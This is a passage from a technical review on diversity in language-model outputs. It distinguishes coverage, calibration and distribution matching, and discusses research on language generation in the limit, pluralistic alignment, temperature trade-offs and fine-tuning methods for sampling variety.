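In words, it is the share of the target's probability that falls on answers the model gives at most 1/N as often as the target does. Lower is better, despite the name. The table shows its value for the samplers above and for the one that returns Wyoming once in a million draws.

| Sampler | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100,000 |
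|---|---|---|---|
| California-heavy | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Wyoming once in a million | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| No Wyoming | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One state per region | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The California-heavy sampler gives each of the other 49 states about 7.5 times less often than it should, so its profile drops to zero once N exceeds 7.5. The profile of the sampler that rarely gives Wyoming stays above zero until N reaches 20,000, and the profile of the sampler that never gives Wyoming stays above zero for every N. Unlike TV or KL, the profile therefore shows roughly how many extra draws would make up for the model's errors.

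*The Coverage Principle* proves that the success of best-of-N depends on the coverage profile at about the same N. If good answers are ten times rarer under the model than under the target, a hundred samples from the model may still include one, but five probably won't.

The profile and KL both come from the logarithm of the ratio P(y)/Q(y). KL is the average of this quantity over the target, and the profile records how often it exceeds a threshold. For N above e, with KL in natural-log units, they satisfy

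Cov_N ≤ KL(target‖model) / (ln N − 1)

A low KL therefore guarantees a good profile for large N, but the bound can be far above the true value. For the California-heavy sampler, whose KL is 1.90 in natural-log units, the bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until N reaches about 500 million, although the true profile is already 0 at N = 8. For the sampler that rarely says Wyoming, the bound at N = 10,000 is 0.022, close to the true value of 0.02.

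In a graph-reasoning experiment reported in *The Coverage Principle*, KL kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile predicted pass@N better than KL did. KL also grew in proportion to output length, but the profile at the end of training didn't.

The paper's main theorem is that ordinary training can produce a good profile even when KL is large. Each time an answer that the model gives N times too rarely appears in the data, it adds ln N to the training loss, compared with the true distribution. If such answers made up much of the data, the true distribution would fit far better than the model, so the model couldn't be the best fit. A few very rare answers can make KL enormous without affecting this argument. For example, if an answer never occurs in the training data and the fitted model gives it probability zero, KL is infinite,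 but the profile is no larger than the answer's true probability.

A good profile doesn't imply coverage in the strict sense, because it weights answers by their target probability. A missing Wyoming counts as an error of 2%. This weighting suits someone who needs one good answer to a typical request, but not someone who needs all fifty states.

### Breadth when the valid set is unknown

So far we have assumed that the valid set is known. The theory of language generation in the limit studies what a program can achieve when it has to infer the valid set from examples. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary picks a language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each example, the generator must produce a new string from the language, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who introduced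 the problem in 2024, proved that success is possible for every countable list of candidates. However, their method can succeed by producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a generator that produces only valid strings can also have breadth, the ability to produce every valid string it hasn't yet seen. Breadth depends only on which strings have a probability above zero. Its definition comes from the mass-covering direction of KL, which is infinite if a valid string is missing. Validity corresponds to a finite KL in the other direction. The California-heavy sampler would have both breadth and validity.

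For most interesting lists of candidates, no generator that works token by token can have both breadth and validity, even with unlimited data. A simple example is the list that contains "all whole numbers" and, for every positive k, "all whole numbers from −k upwards".

1. The examples start with numbers from −1 upwards. The true set could be exactly those numbers, so the generator must at some point restrict itself to them.
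2. The examples then include −2, and after a while the generator must restrict itself to numbers from −2 upwards.
3. If this continues for ever, the examples eventually include every whole number. The true set is then all whole numbers, but the generator has restricted itself to too small a set infinitely often.

Validity alone is easy here, because a generator can always output a number larger than any it has seen. The general proof shows that a generator with both properties could be used to identify the true language, which earlier work had proved impossible for these lists. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that both properties are achievable for any countable list if the generator is given examples of invalid strings. In the example above, learning that −13 is invalid would immediately rule out "all whole numbers".

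The impossibility applies to complete breadth, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured breadth by degree. They put the valid strings in a fixed order and measured the share of the first n that the generator ever produces, as n grows. This is much like recall for an infinite valid set. The original method can have a share of zero, but they designed one whose share always stays above a positive constant. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the best constant a generator can guarantee is 1/2. This is partly because the rules forbid the generator from repeating strings that the adversary has revealed, and the adversary can reveal about half of the valid strings before the generator produces them.

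A high overall share can still leave large gaps. Suppose a generator produces every positive whole number except one after 10, two after 100, three after 1,000 and so on. Its overall share tends to 1, but the gaps keep getting longer. For stories, such a gap might be a topic or style that the model never uses. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require a minimum share in every sufficiently large region. This stricter requirement isn't always achievable, and for some lists of candidates the highest share that can be guaranteed is zero.

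All of these generators must eventually stop making mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows some rate of invalid strings and finds that some lists of candidates can't be generated with a lower error rate or a higher density. It is still an open question when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

### Breadth and representation

*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) adds a requirement on frequencies, which breadth does not constrain. After each example, the generator produces a probability distribution. The probability of each group must be within a tolerance α of that group's share of the distinct examples so far. If a third of the examples are cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, the generator must produce each animal about a third of the time. Representation is therefore approximate calibration under a chosen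 grouping, with the target taken from the data. The generator must also eventually produce only new, valid outputs.

Peale and colleagues point out that this is weaker than breadth in one way and stronger in another. A representative generator doesn't have to produce everything in a group, while a generator with breadth could produce a thousand cat pictures for every picture of another species. The state question also shows that neither property implies the other. The one-state-per-region sampler has the right regional shares but can name only four states, and the California-heavy sampler can name all fifty but has the wrong shares.

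Representation is also much easier to achieve. Peale and colleagues prove that it is possible for any countable list of languages and any countable collection of groups that satisfy a mild condition, even when full breadth is impossible. But some lists that a generator could otherwise learn from a fixed number of examples can't be learned that way when it must represent as few as two groups.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures the error. Peale and colleagues use the largest error in any single group, so that no group is badly underrepresented. With many small groups, this measure can be small even when the total error is large. Suppose each state is its own group with a 2% target. A sampler that names 25 states 4% of the time each and never names the other 25 has a TV of 0.5, but its largest error is only 0.02, the same as the no-Wyoming sampler's.

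## Which requirement a task calls for

Since a model can meet one requirement and fail another, somebody who wants varied answers has to decide which failure would matter. Three questions usually settle it:

1. What goes wrong if an acceptable answer never appears? If the loss is serious, the task needs coverage.
2. What goes wrong if an answer appears too often or too rarely? If that is serious, the task needs calibration.
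3. What goes wrong if the frequencies are right but the pattern across outputs is wrong? If that is serious, the task needs distribution matching, or at least the part of it that concerns the pattern.

Some tasks don't need varied answers, so none of the three requirements applies. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of customer support, where a company wants tight control over what the model tells its customers.

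### Applying the test

Suppose a programmer asks a model for dates to test a booking system. A bug may go unnoticed if 29 February never appears, whereas repeating 1 May forty times only wastes a little computing time. The task therefore needs coverage, and matching the dates of real bookings would make the tests worse. A leap day comes once in 1,461 days, so the programmer would need about 4,400 random dates for a 95% chance of including one. Lists of hypotheses also need coverage, as Sorensen and colleagues point out in *Spectrum Tuning*, because a scientist who wants to test every possible hypothesis needs the model to produce the unlikely ones too.

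Coverage doesn't always have to be complete. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes. A student would benefit from seeing several but hardly needs all 200. Kirsten and colleagues therefore compare the number of different valid answers a model gives with a threshold that depends on the context. In ten attempts, the models they tested gave only Euclid's proof, which fails any threshold above one.

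A lottery needs calibration. If a landlord has a model pick one of fifty applicants for a flat, each should have a 2% chance, and an applicant with a 10% chance has an unfair advantage. The model's answer doesn't need to include all fifty, since only one can get the flat. Calibration concerns the chances before the draw, so a single winner isn't enough to tell whether they were fair.

The positions of correct answers in a multiple-choice exam also need calibration, since students can exploit a letter that is correct too often. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models underused D. Asking for roughly balanced positions across a batch of questions made the positions more even. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro then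 showed almost no position bias on reading-comprehension questions, although smaller models still struggled to balance them.

Exact balance means the positions of the correct answers are no longer independent. If each letter is correct exactly five times in twenty questions, a student who knows nineteen answers can work out the last one. This hardly matters in most exams, and an exam writer can avoid both problems by shuffling the options with a program.

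Independence matters much more when somebody is trying to predict the next output. Suppose a model decides which of five restaurants a health inspector visits each working day. A fixed cycle would give every restaurant a fifth of the visits, but the owners could predict when the inspector would come. The model therefore needs to choose the restaurants with the right frequencies and make each choice independently of the earlier ones.

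With independent choices, however, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the five restaurants gets no visit in ten working days. If the law requires a visit to every restaurant each fortnight, the task needs both coverage and unpredictability. One compromise is to guarantee each restaurant one visit, choose the other five visits independently and shuffle all ten. Each restaurant still has a one-in-five chance of a visit on any given day, but the schedule is somewhat more predictable. An owner who has had no visit by the end of the ninth day knows that the inspector will come on the tenth. This happens to a given restaurant in about 3% of fortnights.

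For simulated populations, the requirement depends on how the researcher uses the answers. Coverage is usually the wrong aim, because a sample of 1,000 simulated people should nearly always omit a view held by one person in 100,000. Calibration is enough if the researcher only wants the percentage of yes answers to a single question. Distribution matching is necessary if the researcher compares groups, combines answers to different questions or follows the same people over time.

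### Is distribution matching the master requirement?

It is tempting to treat distribution matching as the only requirement we need. The argument goes like this:

1. For every task, there is a target distribution that describes the ideal output.
2. A model that matches the target is calibrated.
3. If the draws are independent and the target leaves out no valid answer, the model also eventually achieves coverage.
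4. A developer who achieves distribution matching therefore doesn't need to work on the other two requirements separately.

*Spectrum Tuning* offers some support for this. The method trains a model to predict samples from many distributions. When the model has only a description of the task, it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit, and by matching their frequencies if some are predictably more common. The training objective therefore encourages both coverage and matching. Both often improved in the paper's experiments, though the paper lists them as separate aims.

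Steps 2 and 3 are mathematically sound, but step 3 holds only "eventually", so a finite sample can fall short. A perfect uniform sampler still misses about six or seven states in a hundred draws, and even the human samples that Yang and colleagues compared covered only about 89% of each other.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that matching would deliver coverage if we chose a different target. Instead of 2% for each state, the target could be a list of all fifty states in random order, and a model that matched it would cover every state every time. The inspection schedule is a target of this kind. But we have to decide that coverage matters before we build it into the target, so we can't use matching to decide when a task needs coverage.

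Step 1 is also doubtful, because some tasks have a set of valid answers but no target distribution. For example, no fact determines how often a model should give each of the 200 proofs. Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap* similarly notes that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exists.

If we made the proofs equally likely, the target would depend heavily on how we count them. Suppose that fifty of the 200 are variations on one idea. That idea gets 25% of the probability if we count them separately, but only 1/151, or less than 1%, if we count them as one proof. Coverage also requires us to decide whether to count them as one, but it doesn't require us to give each proof a weight.

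In other cases, there is a true distribution but a model shouldn't reproduce it. Suppose 40% of people believe you must wait 24 hours to report a missing person. A model that matched this distribution would give 40% of worried relatives dangerous advice. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to values: "Not every expressed preference should be surfaced, weighted, or enacted." But a researcher who studies popular misconceptions would want 40% of the model's answers to repeat the 24-hour belief.

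One remedy in the *Roadmap* is to restrict the target to reasonable answers. If three views have 50%, 30% and 20% support and the last is unacceptable, the new target is 62.5% and 37.5%. This keeps the proportions among the remaining views, but somebody first has to decide which views are acceptable, because how common a view is in the population doesn't determine whether it is acceptable.

So the argument holds only if somebody has already answered the three questions and specified a complete target, including which answers are acceptable and what a whole sample should look like. Matching is also more than many tasks need. The programmer with the booking system, for example, needs only a list of awkward dates, in any order.

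### Is coverage enough if users can choose?

How often a model gives each answer may not matter when every acceptable answer is available and one user sees them all, can judge them and needs only one, because that user can pick the one they want. Someone looking for a book title doesn't care whether the model proposed it once or five times.

But people usually see one output, so it helps them little that the California-heavy sampler can eventually name every state. Drawing more outputs helps only up to a point. The researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten outputs per prompt and found long blocks of generated text overwhelming.

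Users also have to know that other answers exist. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish between the variety people see in ordinary use and the variety they can get by asking for alternatives. A student who sees only Euclid's proof may not realize that there are others. Across many students, that proof then gets nearly all the attention, even if the model could produce a dozen more.

In many tasks, nobody is supposed to choose the outcome. Applicants can't pick the winner of a lottery, and a restaurant owner shouldn't pick the day of the inspection. In a simulation, a program usually collects and counts the answers, so any error in their frequencies carries over into the result.

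A complete list can still mislead a reader who has to judge the options. If it gives one line each to a view that nearly all specialists hold and a view that three of them hold, the two can look equally well supported. The *Roadmap* warns about this false balance and suggests that the model state the support for each answer. This is another case where a task calls for two requirements at once. For example, a council that wants to know what residents think of a new cycle lane needs every reasonable view and the share of people who hold it.

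The model can put all of this in a single reply, so it doesn't have to sample answers at the right rates. The experiments with GPT-4o showed that models can be much better at writing out a distribution than at sampling from it. The shares still have to be right, and the *Roadmap* notes that current models struggle to express how certain or well supported an answer is.

### Who sets the target?

When a task needs calibration or distribution matching, somebody has to choose the target. "Name a random city" could mean that every city is equally likely, or that a city's chance is proportional to its population. In a country with one city of 9.1 million people and nine cities of 100,000, the large city should come up 10% of the time under the first reading and 91% under the second. The total variation distance between these two targets is 0.81, so a model that matches one perfectly is far from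 the other.

Either reading can be right. A teacher writing a geography quiz probably wants all the cities equally likely, while a novelist who needs a realistic birthplace for a character probably wants them weighted by population.

Equal probabilities depend on what goes on the list, so they aren't a neutral default. If we choose a lower minimum size for a city, so that forty towns of 10,000 people also count, the large city's share under the uniform target falls from 10% to 2%. Its share by population only falls from 91% to 87.5%.

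Researchers often assume a uniform target. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that "all valid responses are equally preferred" when they define diversity. This assumption is reasonable for measuring how concentrated a model's answers are, but a low score doesn't mean the answers are wrong for every purpose. For example, a model that named cities in proportion to their population would score badly.

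A single task can also mix different kinds of target. When Zhao and colleagues had models describe people in coats, the target percentages for gender and ethnicity came from US census figures, but the seven coat colours were meant to be equally likely. Under the census target, about 65 in 1,000 descriptions should be of Asian people. That suits a dataset meant to resemble the US population, but someone testing an image system equally well on every group would want equal numbers. The height target was a single distribution for everybody, with no rule for how height should vary with gender, so a model could meet every target while describing men and women who are equally tall on average.

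The person who writes the prompt can state the target, and for lotteries and exams there may be rules that set it. The difficult case is a general assistant whose users don't say what they want. The *Roadmap* raises this problem for ChatGPT, which has no single population to represent. Developers could have the model ask users what they want, or state its assumption, for example that it chose from all cities with more than 100,000 people. If they do nothing, the target defaults to whatever distribution training produced, such as one in which the model names Valparaíso nearly every time it is asked for a random city.

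### How other classifications compare

The *Roadmap* describes three kinds of pluralism, two of which are close to coverage and calibration. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The model must also leave out unreasonable answers, so Overton pluralism combines coverage with validity.

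The main difference from coverage over independent draws is that a single response can be enough. A model could fully satisfy the definition by giving the same overview of every reasonable position each time.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each response as often as a chosen population does. Researchers usually test it one question at a time, so the test measures calibration, with the population's answers as the target. Distributional pluralism doesn't apply to a lottery or the answer positions in an exam, where the target comes from a rule rather than from people's answers. The terms overlap in the literature. For example, Yang and colleagues describe LLM Coverage as a measure of distributional pluralism, although it ignores how often a model gives each answer.

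The *Roadmap* acknowledges that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. If 70% of people favour a policy and 30% oppose it, a model that always presents both sides never answers as any of those people would. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal to move from distributional to Overton pluralism. That move may be sensible for a model that gives advice, but it would make a model useless as a simulated survey respondent.

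Steerable pluralism, the third kind in the *Roadmap*, is the ability to answer from a requested perspective, such as a particular school of philosophy. It concerns how answers depend on context, which is one part of distribution matching. *Spectrum Tuning* has a related aim, in-context steerability, which means adjusting the output to new information such as examples of a user's writing. Its other two aims are coverage of valid outputs and distributional alignment, which it distinguishes by whether there is a target distribution. It has no separate requirement for calibration to a target, and the "calibration" it reports is confidence calibration.

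*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain et al.) sorts tasks into eight categories by what should differ between responses. The table gives an example from each category and the requirement that the three questions suggest for it.

| Example | What should differ, according to Jain and colleagues | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing | None |
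| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The correct answer | Coverage for a list, calibration for a random pick |
| Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | The option | Calibration, with independence between rolls |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The solution strategy | Coverage of strategies, with one final answer |
| Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The solution strategy | Coverage |
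| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | Coverage, with the support for each view if they conflict |
| Tell me a riddle. | The creative elements | Coverage |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective | Coverage |

The first row matters because general attempts to increase variety can harm answers to those tasks. When Jain and colleagues used higher temperatures or asked for different responses, models gave an average of two different answers in five attempts at questions with one correct answer. When the prompt specified what should vary and what shouldn't, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one answer.

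In a test of the taxonomy, 22 people judged whether the responses in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half used their own judgement, and the other half saw the relevant definition from the taxonomy. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Language models that used the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the unguided group, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance.

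This is good evidence that the definitions match what people already consider different, although the study used only 15 pairs per category and left out the maths problems because the annotators lacked the expertise. The annotators judged only whether two responses differed, not how often each answer should appear, so the result supports a way to group outputs but not any particular target.

Jain and colleagues score a model by the number of different responses it gives in five attempts, and they treat 5 as the best score for every category except questions with a single correct answer. A fair die shows five different numbers in five rolls only about 9% of the time, and it would score 3.6 on average. A model that always scores 5 therefore simulates die rolls poorly, although its answers would suit a request to list the faces of a die.

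## Language models that meet one requirement and miss another

Pretrained language models, which have only learned to predict text, can give answers in more accurate proportions than instruction-tuned models but produce fewer different valid answers. Sorensen and colleagues found this in *Spectrum Tuning* when they compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

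### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Sorensen and colleagues tested frequencies on seven datasets with known target distributions, such as those of survey answers, book preferences and the colours of balls in an urn. Each prompt described the situation and asked a question with two to seven possible answers. They computed the model's probability for every valid answer, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and measured their JS divergence from the target.

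The paper tested variety on 22 other tasks, each with many valid answers that a program can check. Every model made 100 draws per task at T = 1. The yield is the number of distinct valid answers among those draws. Some prompts contained only a description of the task, some contained only three example answers, and some contained both. The third row of the table shows the same models after training with the paper's own method.

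| Average over the three families | JS divergence | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples | Yield, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the pretrained models matched the target frequencies much more closely than the instruction-tuned ones, but their yield was half as high because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. Those valid answers were varied. The instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but kept repeating them. For Gemma and Qwen, only about 5% of the valid answers were distinct.

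The pretrained models had a similar problem in the frequency test, where they assigned only about half of their probability to valid answers. Rescaling removes this error, so the score measures only the proportions among valid answers.

With three examples in the prompt, the order for yield reverses, and the pretrained models produce 37.2 distinct valid answers against 21.5, presumably because the examples show what a valid answer looks like. They are then better on both calibration and coverage, so pretrained models do not always have worse coverage.

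Yields also differed widely between families, which the averages don't show. The instruction-tuned Llama had a yield of 24, while the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models had yields of only 5 or 6. The pretrained Qwen had a yield of about 10, so it was better than its instruction-tuned version on both measures. Since the pretrained average was 5.8, the pretrained Llama's yield was at most 7. Llama is therefore the only family in which the instruction-tuned version was clearly better on yield and the pretrained version clearly better on JS divergence. Averaged over the seven datasets, the pretrained Llama had a divergence of 0.090 and the instruction-tuned Llama 0.150. The pretrained model had the lower divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was the urn task, where the instruction-tuned Llama was closer to the target than the pretrained one (0.086 against 0.124).

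The frequency and yield tests used different tasks, so they don't show a single set of answers with both good frequencies and poor coverage. The yield also counts two valid outputs as different whenever their text differs at all, which favours models that vary their wording.

### Training on many distributions at once

The Spectrum-tuned models did better than both other versions on both averages. Each training text starts with a description, such as a request for random countries in Asia, and continues with a shuffled list of outputs that fit it. The loss counts only the outputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, and for later ones it can also use the earlier outputs.

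The descriptions and outputs came from more than 40 sources, and the test data came from separate ones. On the frequency test, the method improved on the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The gain in yield was much larger, at least when the prompt had only a description.

Even with this method, a change that improves the frequencies can lower the yield. Sorensen and colleagues used special tokens to mark where the description and outputs begin, and normally copied the tokens' starting values from the instruction-tuned model. When they used the values for ordinary brackets instead, the JS divergence improved slightly, from 0.069 to 0.063, but the yield from a description fell from 36.7 to 28.0. Smaller training batches improved both measures.

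Another part of distribution matching is how well a model adjusts to context, for example by predicting someone's next answer from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy on such tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. Spectrum tuning mostly restored performance to the level of the pretrained model but rarely exceeded it.

The method produces a worse assistant than instruction tuning does. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 5.9 and the instruction-tuned one scored 53.8. The Spectrum-tuned model also followed instructions about half as reliably. On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, human judges found more distinct valid replies from it than from the pretrained or instruction-tuned version, but on a second set of prompts it was no better than the pretrained model. Many prompts in the second set had specific requirements,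 such as an answer in five words, and the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored them.

### A lower loss with worse calibration

A model can reduce its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, while its confidence calibration gets worse. Suppose half of all answers are yes, and a forecaster always gives yes a 50% probability. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and its loss is 0.69. A second forecaster is right 85% of the time but always claims to be 95% confident. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points, but its loss is lower, at 0.49, because its forecasts contain much more information.

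One Gemma result looks like a real example. The task was to predict how individual people in the UK would answer opinion questions. Spectrum tuning lowered the loss from 2.50 to 2.47 but raised the expected calibration error from 0.069 to 0.116. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the predictions into ten confidence bands.

The improvement in loss is probably not significant, because it is by far the smallest of the 15 differences in loss, and Sorensen and colleagues report a statistical tie in one of those comparisons. They give no significance test for the calibration errors. The Gemma case therefore better supports the claim that calibration can get worse without a rise in loss than the claim that the two moved in opposite directions. It was also unusual, as the Spectrum-tuned models had the lowest calibration error in 9 of 15 comparisons.

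### Asking for variety in the prompt

*SimpleStrat*, from 2024, is meant to spread out a model's answers without training. The model first suggests ways to divide the possible answers, such as states east or west of the Mississippi, and then estimates the share of answers in each part. For every draw, the software picks a part at random according to these shares and adds it to the prompt, so one request might be for a state east of the Mississippi and the next for one west of it.

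The paper tests this on CoverageQA, which has 105 questions with an average of 28.7 valid answers each. Most of the questions combine facts from the public database Wikidata, such as "is a country in Europe" and "uses the euro". The recall gain of 0.05 on GPT-4o is therefore about one and a half more valid answers on an average question.

That is a smaller number than the drop of 0.36 in KL divergence on the Llama 3 models, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and have different scales. A simple example shows how differently the two measures can respond to the same change.

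The California-heavy sampler answers California 87% of the time. Suppose we split the states into an eastern and a western half of 25 each, and ask for a state from one half or the other with equal probability. If the model still gives one state 87% of the time within each half and spreads the remaining 13% over the other 24, then two states, perhaps California and New York, each have a probability of 43.5%.

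| | KL(model‖target) | Expected recall in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 4.36 bits | 0.25 |
| Two halves | 3.49 bits | 0.27 |

The split removes a fifth of the divergence but adds only one state to the sample on average. The other 48 states are hardly more likely than before, and recall depends mostly on them. More divisions would help, as long as the model can still give valid answers to the narrower requests. SimpleStrat usually combines several divisions, but it estimates the share of answers in each combination as if the divisions were independent, which can distort the frequencies. If most northern answers were also eastern, for example, it would request northwestern ones too often.

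### Why temperature can't convert one success into another

Changing the temperature works poorly, whether we raise it to get more variety from an instruction-tuned model that already gives valid answers or lower it to get rid of a pretrained model's invalid answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why by separating two properties of a model's next-token probabilities.

- **Order calibration** means that no invalid token is more likely than a valid one. A token is valid here if at least one valid answer can still follow it.
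- **Shape calibration** means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that it can lead to.

On the state question, suppose every word is one token. Four states begin with "New", so a shape-calibrated model gives "New" a probability of 4/50, or 8%, and "Texas" 2%. After "New", it gives "Hampshire", "Jersey", "Mexico" and "York" 25% each. Every state then has a total probability of 2%. Shape calibration is therefore calibration to a uniform target, one token at a time. Order calibration is weaker, but it is enough for discarding every invalid token without losing a valid one.

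A model with perfect order calibration can still have a trade-off between validity and variety. Suppose a valid answer has ten tokens and exactly two tokens are valid at each position, so there are 1,024 valid answers. The model always ranks the two valid tokens first, but each token in the ranking is ten times less likely than the one before it. The last column gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same spread as the model's valid ones.

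| Temperature | Validity | Effective number of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |
| 3 | 9% | 516 |

At T = 1, the valid answers are only slightly more varied than 21 equally likely ones would be. At T = 3, they have half of the possible variety, but more than nine in ten answers are invalid. The losses at T = 1 are small at each position, where the model picks a valid token 99% of the time and has about two-thirds of the possible variety. They compound over ten positions, leaving about 90% of answers valid (0.99^10) and about 2% of the possible variety (0.68^10).

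Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that probabilities fall by a constant factor down the ranking, that the valid tokens come first, and that the number of valid tokens depends only on the position. If a fraction 1 − ε of the answers must be valid, then

diversity ≤ e^(−m·c(ε)),

where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. As ε approaches zero, c(ε) approaches ln 2. So when almost every answer has to be valid, each additional choice halves the upper limit on diversity. Real distributions are less regular, but in tests with random digits the trade-off also got worse as the sequences got longer.

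In the ten-token example, the software could discard everything except the top two tokens at each position and then set the temperature very high. Every answer would be valid, and all 1,024 would be about equally likely. This requires knowing how many tokens are valid, which can vary by position. On the state question, dozens of first words are possible, only four can follow "New" and only one can follow "Rhode". The usual filters keep a fixed number of tokens, a fixed share of the probability or every token above a fixed fraction of the top one's probability. None of these rules keeps the right number of tokens at every position.

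Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a filter the number of valid tokens at each position, but not which tokens were valid. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random state, the filter achieved perfect validity and perfect diversity. The model therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and only the shape of its distribution was wrong. Ordinary filters couldn't produce all fifty states at equal rates without also letting in invalid answers.

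The ranking itself is wrong on harder tasks. When the numbers in a random sequence also had to satisfy a limit on their sum, even the filter with the correct counts fell short of perfect validity and diversity. For open-ended text, the researchers forced a model to continue with a particular token, let it complete the answer with its most likely tokens and had another model judge the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a very short story that began with "In". The token at rank 208 led to a story that started "Ineeded to write a story", which the judge marked as invalid. The token at rank 35,007 was "Darth", which led to a good story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle. A filter that allows the droid story would also allow many bad openings.

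These labels are approximate because the judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, and a token that leads to one bad story could also lead to a good one. Still, the same pattern appeared with ten sampled continuations for each token instead of only the most likely one. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

Other experiments support the conclusion that adjusting temperature isn't enough. Sorensen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 for every model. Even with each model at its best temperature, the Spectrum-tuned version had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model family and prompt.

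### Does training on frequencies also increase variety?

If decoding can't fix a model's probabilities, training has to change them. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* uses a method called Calibration Fine-Tuning to teach a model to draw random numbers from stated distributions. The training set has 1,988 prompts that cover 24 families of distributions, and each prompt asks for a single number. The paper then tests whether the model also becomes more varied when it names cities or writes stories.

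The method has two versions. In the hard-target version, a program draws numbers from the target distribution, and the model learns to predict them like ordinary text. The soft-target version calculates the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target is 12 with probability 0.5, 15 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.3, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and 5 otherwise. The model learns to match these probabilities directly, so it needs about a tenth as many training steps as in the hard-target version.

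Both versions reduced the error by a median factor of two to four across 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, tested on 12 families of distributions outside the training set. The error is the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target. The improvement didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

Training on numbers also made most of the models more varied in ordinary language. The researchers wrote 102 prompts asking for a random city, animal, food and so on, and sampled 100 answers to each. The share of distinct answers rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with hard ones. It fell for three others, including Llama-3.2-3B, where it dropped from 36% to 19% even though the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability tripled. The variety of a model's first tokens is evidently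 a poor guide to the variety of its complete answers.

The count of distinct outputs includes invalid ones, so a rise could partly come from new mistakes. Results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, suggest that this matters.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Before | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct outputs on open-ended prompts | 36% | 73% | 77% |
| TV from equal answer positions in exam questions | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
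| NoveltyBench utility | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

After soft-target training, the model gave about twice as many distinct outputs, and the correct answers in its multiple-choice questions were much more evenly spread over A to D. However, the TV figures include only questions in a readable format, and there were far fewer of these after training. The model's NoveltyBench utility, which rewards replies that are both different and good, fell. So the model became more varied and better calibrated by some measures but less useful. Across all 12 models, however, eight gained utility, and the mid-sized and larger ones from the Qwen and Gemma families gained the most.

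The training often damaged other abilities too. Scores on grade-school maths problems fell substantially, perhaps because the models had practised giving short answers without reasoning. The smaller models tended to do worse on a set of general tests, but several of the larger ones improved.

The researchers point out that an ordinary random-number generator is exact and needs less computation when someone can write down the target distribution. Their method is more interesting for requests like "name a random city", where nobody has a list of answers ready. But it is also hardest to tell whether greater variety means better coverage for these requests.

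### Rewarding each draw

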